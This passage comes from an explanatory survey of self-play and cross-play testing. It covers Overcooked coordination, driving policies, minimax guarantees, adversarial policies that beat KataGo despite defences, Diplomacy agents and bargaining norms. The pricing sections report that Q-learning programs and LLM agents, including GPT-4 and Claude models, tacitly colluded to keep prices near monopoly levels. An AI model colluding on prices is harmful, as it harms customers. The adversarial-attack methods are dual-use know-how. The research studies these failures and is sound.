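The researchers then designed kitchens where coverage should not be enough. Cooks see only the cells near them, and the recipe changes at random. Only one cook can see the sign that shows the current recipe, so the other has to find it out another way. In the "grounded" kitchens, the first cook can take a small penalty to press a button that reveals the recipe to both. In the "test-time" kitchens, the only reliable information is whether a delivery was correct, so the two have to work out a code as they play. In the "demo" kitchens,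 a cook can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

Ordinary self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 points when paired with copies of themselves in these kitchens. The table gives their average scores with separately trained agents of the same type. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for mistakes.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
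|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Varied starts made a large difference only in the simple demo kitchen, probably because an ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe without any agreed signal. In the other kitchens, self-play agents had invented signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners misread. Other-Play, which trains an agent with a randomly relabelled version of itself, usually helped, but scores with unfamiliar partners stayed far below those with copies. Fictitious Co-Play often had the smallest gap between the two scores, mainly because it also scored poorly with copies (64 points in the simple grounded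 kitchen, against 154 for self-play).

### Telling the two causes apart

The size of a cross-play gap doesn't show whether the partners follow different conventions or one of them is in an unfamiliar situation. In the lever game, each player makes a single choice, so a partner cannot create an unfamiliar situation and the whole gap comes from conventions. Gessler and colleagues constructed the opposite case, the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and must press one of several buttons. Each button can light either of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one.

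Bob can always answer correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so the game requires no agreement between them. Yet ten pairs trained by self-play got perfect scores together and failed when the researchers mixed the pairs. Each Alice had settled on certain buttons, so her Bob had learned nothing about the other bulbs. The researchers also trained an agent with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. That agent learned what every bulb meant and scored perfectly with all ten.

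These experiments suggest a test for why agents score worse with one another than with copies of themselves. The tester first checks that each agent scores well with a copy, since failed training runs can also cause a gap. The tester then records the situations that arise when the agents play with one another, trains each agent again by self-play from those situations, and repeats the cross-play. If the gap closes, the agents lacked state coverage and had no serious disagreement about conventions. If it remains, as it did in the test-time kitchens, conventions are the likely cause.

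A gap that remains is weaker evidence than one that closes, because the recorded situations may still be too few, or the agent may misjudge how its partner will behave, like the planning program that expected people to move perfectly. A tester can strengthen the test by looking for one fixed policy that does well with every partner, as the agent trained on random buttons did. If such a policy exists, nobody needed to know the partner's convention. The tester can avoid the preview problem by collecting the situations from one set of agents and running the final cross-play with another.

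The result affects which remedy to choose. Better coverage requires more varied practice, which a developer can arrange alone. Resolving a clash of conventions requires a rule that unfamiliar partners would also find, information about the partner, or an agent that can adapt during play.

### Many kitchens with one partner

Carroll and colleagues' proposal to train one agent on many kitchens led to the best evidence for self-play. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents only with copies of themselves but changed the task constantly. Their program can generate about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They reserved the five standard kitchens for testing.

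In one small test game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while standing on different green cells. Agents trained by ordinary self-play learn a fixed rule, such as "red goes up and blue goes down", and clash with agents that learned the reverse. Agents trained with random starting and goal positions scored 0.931 with partners they hadn't trained with, in an arrangement they had never seen. The best possible score there was about 0.955.

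The agents in this game clash over a convention, and varying the task largely removed the clash. Moving the goals probably makes a rule like "red goes up" useless, so agents have to learn something more general that a stranger is also likely to learn, such as taking the cell the partner is not heading for. Varied tasks can therefore address both causes of the gap.

In Overcooked, agents trained on many kitchens did better with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens than agents trained specifically on each one, including Fictitious Co-Play agents. A high cross-play score could arise because agents from every run happened to learn the same habit, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different training methods. The agents trained on many kitchens still did better. In 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents, which had each practised in only one kitchen,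 scored zero with unfamiliar partners. E3T is a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains the agent to predict them.

The researchers tested the agents with 80 people, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The agents trained on many kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated these agents as better partners, and these agents collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way and follows its partner's lead loses points when the partner plays poorly.

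These results suggest that self-play training can prepare an agent for strangers, but the researchers had to test the agent with strangers to find out.

Varying the partners as well may help further. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents on 6,000 generated kitchens with a growing pool of earlier versions, favouring the combinations of kitchen and partner that went worst. In five new kitchens, with a partner that imitated human players, these agents did better than those trained by self-play on random kitchens. The comparison changed both the partners and how kitchens were chosen, so it does not show how much the partners contributed. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also varies both partners and kitchens. In a study with 73 participants, it reports better coordination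 with people than Fictitious Co-Play or Jha and colleagues' method.

### Self-play on the road

Driving involves far more varied situations than a kitchen. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have been in variants of zero-sum games, whereas drivers' interests probably overlap in part. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, nonetheless trained a driving policy at Apple entirely by self-play, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. One network controlled all the road users, sometimes more than a hundred at once, but the copies differed in vehicle type, turning circle and how strictly they obeyed traffic laws.

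The policy beat the previous best results on three independent benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The earlier leaders were specialised systems, often trained on data from the benchmark itself, while this policy had seen no human driving. CARLA is a synthetic simulator with software-controlled traffic. In the tests based on real-world driving, the other cars replayed recordings of human drivers. These tests measure state coverage, meaning whether the agent can handle situations that people create. They are a weaker test of conventions between drivers, because a replayed car keeps to its path whatever the agent does, while a person might slow down, wave the agent through or take offence.

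*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or more than 3 million simulated kilometres, in a self-play evaluation. The same network was therefore driving all the traffic, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the policy would have an incident among other drivers.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with different software, with the long-term goal of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies performed worse than Apple's, and the paper analyses where they fail, which traffic rules they learn and where their driving differs from people's.

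Greater scale can help self-play cover more situations. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that the range of situations grows directly with the computing power used for self-play, while human recordings are expensive to extend. But a policy can practise for billions of kilometres without learning which of several workable customs people follow. Human driving data is one way to teach these customs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines self-play with a small amount of such data. *TerraZero* (2026) describes another method, HR-PPO, which trains a self-play policy to stay close to recorded human driving. This keeps the policy human-like but limits how far it can explore beyond the recordings.

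## Two-player competition, where self-play has a guarantee

If self-play reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can beat the resulting strategy on average, including opponents the agent has never faced. Cooperative games lack this guarantee, and a policy that works well with its copy can fail with an unfamiliar partner.

### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Suppose Ann and Bob play a zero-sum game. Let u(x, y) be Ann's average payoff when she uses strategy x and Bob uses strategy y, so that Bob's payoff is −u(x, y). A strategy may be a mixture, such as playing rock half the time. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for such games in 1928, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in this form:

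max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

On the left, Ann commits to a mixture and Bob then picks his best reply. In the middle, Bob commits first and Ann replies. The two results are equal, so neither player loses anything by announcing a well-chosen mixture first. The number v is the game's fair value. If the game is the same for both players, v is zero, which corresponds to a 50% score when a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half.

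The guarantee follows from the definition of an equilibrium, in which Bob cannot gain by changing only his own strategy. Since Bob's gains are Ann's losses, no change Bob makes can hurt Ann. Her equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least v against every opponent, including ones that play in ways she has never seen.

An equilibrium in a cooperative game gives no such protection. Two agents that always pull lever 3 in the lever game are in equilibrium, but if one switches to lever 7, both lose the reward. Equilibrium means only that neither player can gain by switching alone, and in a cooperative game a switch can hurt both players.

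Two-player zero-sum games can have several equilibria, but these are interchangeable, as *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) shows with a short proof. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, and let u be Ann's payoff. Ann cannot gain by switching from x₁ to x₂ in the first, so u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁). Bob cannot gain by switching from y₂ to y₁ in the second, so his switch cannot lower Ann's payoff, and u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂). So u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂). The same argument with the labels swapped gives u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁), so all the payoffs are equal, and (x₁, y₂) is an equilibrium too.

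Ann and Bob can therefore train separately, settle on different equilibria and still play each other without either doing worse. This is not true of driving, where someone who keeps to the left while everyone else keeps to the right will crash. Bargaining also has many equilibria, and the two sides cannot safely follow different ones.

### Why self-play can find the equilibrium

Jha and colleagues explain that self-play suits zero-sum games because each copy earns more by finding a flaw in the other, so training keeps producing new situations and fixing old weaknesses. In a cooperative game, two copies that have found a good arrangement have no reason to look for another.

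The simplest form of self-play can still cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns the best reply to its latest copy moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. One solution is fictitious play, in which the agent learns the best reply to the average of all its copy's past play. Its own average play then approaches one third of each move, which is the equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealized versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium in this way.

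Training usually stops short of the equilibrium, but the guarantee weakens gradually. According to *BL-WoLF*, a paper on learning in zero-sum games, a strategy within ε of the best possible guarantee still earns at least v − ε against any opponent. A tester needs to know how large ε is, but a copy test cannot measure it.

### Three strategies with the same copy-test score

Any agent scores 50% against its copy. Three ways to play rock-paper-scissors show how much agents with that same score can differ. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

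An agent that always plays rock ties every round with its copy and loses every round to paper. A second agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its average results against each fixed reply are:

- Against paper, it loses when it plays rock and wins when it plays scissors: −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.
- Against rock, it wins with paper and loses with scissors: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.
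- Against scissors, it wins with rock and loses with paper: 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The best reply is paper, which wins 0.25 a round. An opponent that mixes its replies gets an average of the three results, so it cannot do better. The game's fair value is zero, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Against a copy | Against paper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
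| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents score 50% against copies of themselves, although one of them loses every round to the right opponent and another loses to nobody. The guarantee comes from the equilibrium, and a tester cannot tell from that score alone whether training has reached it.

The guarantee also sets only a minimum average score. The equilibrium agent averages zero even against an opponent that always plays scissors, while the second agent wins 0.25 a round against that opponent. In a population with many such opponents, the second agent would rank higher even though it is exploitable. A test with a fixed set of opponents measures how well an agent does against that set, while exploitability measures how badly it could do against any opponent.

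For small games, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. Wang and colleagues note that this is impossible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Testers instead freeze the agent and train an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, because the opponent may have been trained badly.

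### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game by self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

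The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary trained against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Once KataGo had a simple rule about when it could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the modified version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one found a deeper weakness that the original program also had.

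| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

If each side plays each colour equally often, the game's fair value is a 50% win rate. The result at 4,096 visits therefore means KataGo's exploitability is at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50. More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

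The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of one kind of large formation. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single ranking of strength fits all three results.

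A Go expert among the researchers studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

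A copy of KataGo shares this blind spot and has no reason to steer the game towards it. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to remove flaws that are easy to find, but this one survived more than 15,000 GPU-days of training.

### What happened to the defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the attack. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the same attack to win 47% of 400 games against that version when it used 4,096 visits.

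Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence and tested two of their own. In the first, over nine rounds, an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo then learned to defend. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play. New adversaries beat all the defended programs.

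| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

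The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The defences also worked well against attacks the programs had already seen. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but what it learned didn't carry over to new variations, even though people find those no harder to handle.

Since the weakness appeared with both network types, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. Playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration and leave the program with a faulty way of judging these formations. They don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. In the nine-round defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against an adversary, so training against one unfamiliar opponent at a time was evidently not enough either. They suggest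 training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, like those that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego.

KataGo is still strong against unfamiliar opponents who play normal Go. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start because, he told reporters, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the other two (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). But KataGo is vulnerable to an opponent who has studied it, and anyone can download a copy to practise on.

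### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The minimax guarantee also requires exactly two sides. A game with three or more players can be zero-sum and still have all the problems of a cooperative game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that any game becomes zero-sum with the addition of a dummy player who has no moves and whose payoff balances the others'. If the lever game gains a third player who pays out whatever the other two earn, the payoffs sum to zero, but the two active players still have to guess which of nine identical levers a stranger will pull.

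This matters in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and anyone who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. They can rarely make progress unless other players' units support their attacks, and a support order works only if it exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

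Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human game data. They first tested it in a two-player variant, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, it averaged a score of 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Even in this two-player game, the guarantee held only approximately. An opponent trained specifically against DORA won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for additional moves during play.

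In the seven-player game, a draw gives each player a score based on the square of the number of centres they hold. Scores always add up to 100%, so seven copies of any agent, good or bad, average 1/7, or 14.3%. This average is as uninformative as the 50% that two copies average in a two-player game.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, combines a model trained on human games with a short look-ahead. HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained on human games and improved by self-play, but still chose among moves that the human-trained network proposed. The diagonal cells in the table are 14.3% because seven copies of the same agent must average one seventh each.

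| One copy of | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 14.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 14.3% | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% |

A difference in skill alone cannot explain these numbers, because DORA scores below average among SearchBots and SearchBot does far worse among DORAs. The majority's way of playing seems to decide who does well. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did poorly among copies of each other. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% in the reverse arrangement.

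Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run probably settles on a different equilibrium. For example, two players who want to attack a third have to agree on where to attack and who supports whom. Each arrangement can be stable among agents that expect it, but an outsider's orders won't match. Skill can still make up for some of this mismatch. DORA scored 22.8% in games against six copies of DipNet, an agent that does no look-ahead and was trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019).

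*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a later tournament of 200 games with 62 participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. DORA averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five. That is about an average player's score, although the same method had beaten top players in the two-player variant.

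Two agents that also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from a model of human play, averaged 27% and 26%, ranking first and third. The margins of error are about four points, so the results don't prove that these agents are better than the best human players, but the agents were clearly better than DORA. The researchers argue that even unlimited computing power would not have solved DORA's problem. For example, an agent that learns to communicate only with its copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

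Self-play can still work well without the guarantee. It has produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players have few chances to help one another. It has also worked in Dota 2, a video game between two teams, because teammates that share all their information act as a single player.

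## Bargaining and pricing between agents of different developers

When two parties' interests partly conflict, they may both prefer any of several deals to no deal but disagree about which is best. Game theorists call the choice among such stable outcomes equilibrium selection. Two copies of a model tend to agree because they choose by the same rule. Agents from rival developers may choose by different rules and fail to reach a deal, even if each rule is fair. That failure can benefit the public when the deal would have been between sellers at their customers' expense. Testing a model against copies of itself can therefore hide some harms, such as failed bargains, and overstate others, such as collusion between sellers.

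### A small bargaining game

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game that has two possible deals. Suppose Ann's company and Bob's company each send an agent to pick one. Deal X pays Ann's company 4 and Bob's 1, and deal Y pays each company 2. The agents choose at the same time, and if they choose differently, both companies get nothing.

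Both deals are equilibria. If both agents pick X, Ann's agent earns 4 and Bob's earns 1, and either would earn nothing by switching to Y alone. The same reasoning holds for Y.

An agent built to maximise the total payoff picks X, because its total is 5 and Y's is 4. An agent built to help the worse-off party picks Y, because that party gets 2 under Y and 1 under X. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

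| | Bob's agent maximises the total | Bob's agent equalises |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent maximises the total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann's agent equalises | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Averaged over the two seats, the total-maximising agent earns 2.5 with a copy and the equalising agent earns 2. They earn nothing when paired with each other, so the cross-play gap equals their full payoff with copies.

Agents can fail to reach a deal even when neither is selfish. In the bottom-left cell, Ann's agent holds out for Y, which is better for Bob, and Bob's agent holds out for X, which is better for Ann, so both companies get nothing.

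Knowing that both kinds of agent are common doesn't help much. If Ann's agent expects Bob's to pick X with probability r, it earns 4r on average from X and 2(1 − r) from Y, so X is better when r is above 1/3. If Bob's agent expects Ann's to pick X with probability q, it earns q on average from X and 2(1 − q) from Y, so X is better only when q is above 2/3. If both agents believe that half of all agents pick X, Ann's should pick X and Bob's should pick Y, so both get nothing.

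Some bargaining games have an obvious compromise. If the two possible deals paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), the agents could toss a coin that both can see to choose between them. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial rule, meaning one that gives the same result if the parties swap places, selects this compromise. Impartial rules also exclude some lopsided deals. For example, none ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10).

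If X gives the two parties (4, 1) and Y gives them (2, 2), impartial rules can lead to different choices. Maximising the total selects X, while maximising the worse-off party's gain selects Y. A third rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains. X and Y both have a product of 4, but a fair coin toss between them gives average gains of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5. A third developer could therefore reasonably build an agent that proposes a coin toss, and that agent would also fail with partners that refuse to toss.

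### Why separately built agents may disagree

Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have trained their agents on conflicting rules for choosing among acceptable deals. They are concerned with companies that train agents separately, for example to negotiate contracts, and release them without agreeing on a rule. Jesse Clifton, one of the researchers, raised the problem of separately developed systems in 2020. Even careful, well-meaning developers can disagree in this way, since reasonable people disagree about fairness. For example, countries that all want a climate agreement still argue over how to share the costs.

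Testing an agent against copies of itself can't reveal disagreements between agents of different developers. Even separately trained agents from a single developer may fail to agree, as the DORA agents did in Diplomacy.

The problem may be smaller in practice, because agents that keep learning after release could adapt to one another, and agents that can talk can make offers and concede. But adapting takes repeated meetings, and the negotiations with the highest stakes may be rare. Developers could prepare for them by training their agents together, but that would require access to systems that competitors guard closely. The problem could also be worse than in the game, because Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, whereas real negotiators often have reasons to hide theirs.

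### What happened when separately trained agents bargained

The researchers compared two kinds of game. The first kind, which includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coin Game, has one obvious way to cooperate. In Coin Game, a red player and a blue player each gain a point for any coin they collect but lose two points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour, so both do best by collecting only their own.

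The other two games involve bargaining. One repeats the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other changes Coin Game so that two coins appear at once. The players can collect one coin only by reaching it together, which benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other coin. The players' total payoff is highest if they always go for the shared coin. Under a rule that also counts equality, the less favoured player sometimes takes a coin alone.

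Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) makes an agent take into account how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns, and the developer doesn't specify a fairness rule. The other method, a form of tit-for-tat, trains one policy to cooperate according to a chosen fairness rule and another to punish. The agent switches to the punishing policy when its partner strays from the cooperative one.

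In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents cooperated both with their training partners and with agents from other runs. In the (4, 1)/(2, 2) game, different runs settled on different deals, and agents from different runs often failed to agree. Across the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same fairness rule and sharply when they followed different rules.

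The table gives scores for separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining version of Coin Game. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two rules, and 0 means cooperation failed. The "equality" rule subtracts a penalty from the total when the players' earnings differ.

| First agent's rule | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
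|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two rules score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because the players' positions are unequal. If the favoured player values equality and the other values the total, the favoured player would let the other take extra coins, but the other doesn't take them, so neither has anything to punish. If they swap rules, the less favoured player takes those extra coins, which its partner treats as cheating. Stastny and colleagues found that agents in this game punished some moves that were attempts to follow another fair rule.

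### Agents that can change their rule

The "either" agents in the table are what Stastny and colleagues call norm-adaptive. Each starts with one fairness rule from its list. If its partner makes an unexpected move that fits another rule on the list, the agent picks a rule from the list again at random. It punishes only moves that fit no rule on the list. In the repeated (4, 1)/(2, 2) game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

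If Ann's agent is flexible and accepts either deal, while Bob's accepts only Y, they always settle on Y, and Ann gets 2 when she might have had 4. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, but two stubborn agents with different rules get nothing. Testing against copies wouldn't discourage stubbornness, because stubborn agents do well with copies of themselves. In the table, two equality agents score 0.95 and two flexible agents score 0.91.

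Stastny and colleagues also show that better agent design can't remove this trade-off. Suppose Ann's agent plays an equilibrium strategy that leads to X with its own kind, and Bob's plays one that leads to Y. Ann can't earn more than 2 against Bob's agent, because then she could gain by abandoning the Y equilibrium, and Y would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, Bob can't earn more than 1 against Ann's agent. The pair can therefore earn at most (2, 1), which is no better for either company than the deal it likes less. To do better with such partners, an agent has to give up its own equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

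### Pricing programs that learned together

In pricing, sellers gain from a deal at their customers' expense. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high without an explicit agreement. They compare prices with the competitive price, at which no seller gains in a single round by changing its price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would charge. The collusion index is 0 when the sellers' average profit equals the competitive level and 1 when it equals the monopoly level.

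Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Without being told to collude, they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own before gradually raising prices again.

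Each program had its own table, so the programs weren't strictly copies. But the researchers measured how each one behaved with the partner it had learned with, much as a copy test does for an agent trained by self-play.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the experiment and added unfamiliar rivals. Each program chose among 20 prices and could see both sellers' last prices, which gave 400 possible situations. Learning took more than two million rounds on average. With their training partners, the programs reached a collusion index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs.

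The researchers then took one program from each of two training runs that differed only in the random seed, stopped them from learning, and put them in the same market. Collusion disappeared, and profits fell to about the competitive level and did not recover in longer simulations. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, the collusion index fell by 72% on average. For programs like these, a test with the training partner greatly overstates the harm to customers.

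Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed the failure to programs adapting too closely to one rival. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but learn different ways of punishing a price cut and returning to that price. When the researchers combined one program from each pair, prices often settled elsewhere. The high price was a convention in the earlier sense, and it depended on a sequence of responses that only the training partner completed.

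Eschenbaum and colleagues found two ways for collusion to survive a change of rival. If the programs kept learning in the new market, a fairly high level of collusion returned, but this took so many rounds that the researchers doubt it could happen in a real market. With simpler programs that could see only their own last price, the collusion index in markets with higher costs was almost the same against an unfamiliar rival as against the training partner. Competing firms might therefore make collusion more robust by coordinating the design of their software without discussing prices. The researchers suggest that regulators watch for such coordination.

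### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't learn its pricing strategy against one rival, so there is less reason to expect its collusion to stop when the rival changes. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. Its main experiment gave every firm the same model, as Anthropic's pricing game did with copies of Claude. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't communicate, and the researchers didn't tell them that the competitor was a computer program.

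Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and profits came close to the monopoly level with the first. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

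The agents write down plans for their next round. To test why prices were high, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. A wish to avoid price wars therefore seems to explain part of the high prices.

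Fish and colleagues also tested a market where the two agents had different prompts, but both were GPT-4. Both still priced above the competitive level. The agent with the first prompt charged less than it did against an agent with the same prompt, and the agent with the second prompt earned more than its rival. Tests that only pair agents with the same prompt can't reveal these differences.

### Markets with four developers' models

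*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) directly tests markets with different models. Four firms compete, each run by one of four inexpensive models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested 11 of the 35 possible compositions: the four same-model markets, the six markets with two firms of one model and two of another, and the one market with a firm for each model. Each ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the scores below come from the last 50 rounds. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

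| Firms in the market | Collusion index | Average of the matching same-model markets | Runs with settled prices (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
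| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

The score for four GPT firms was negative because they priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price, so they lost customers and earned little. Customers were slightly worse off than under a monopoly.

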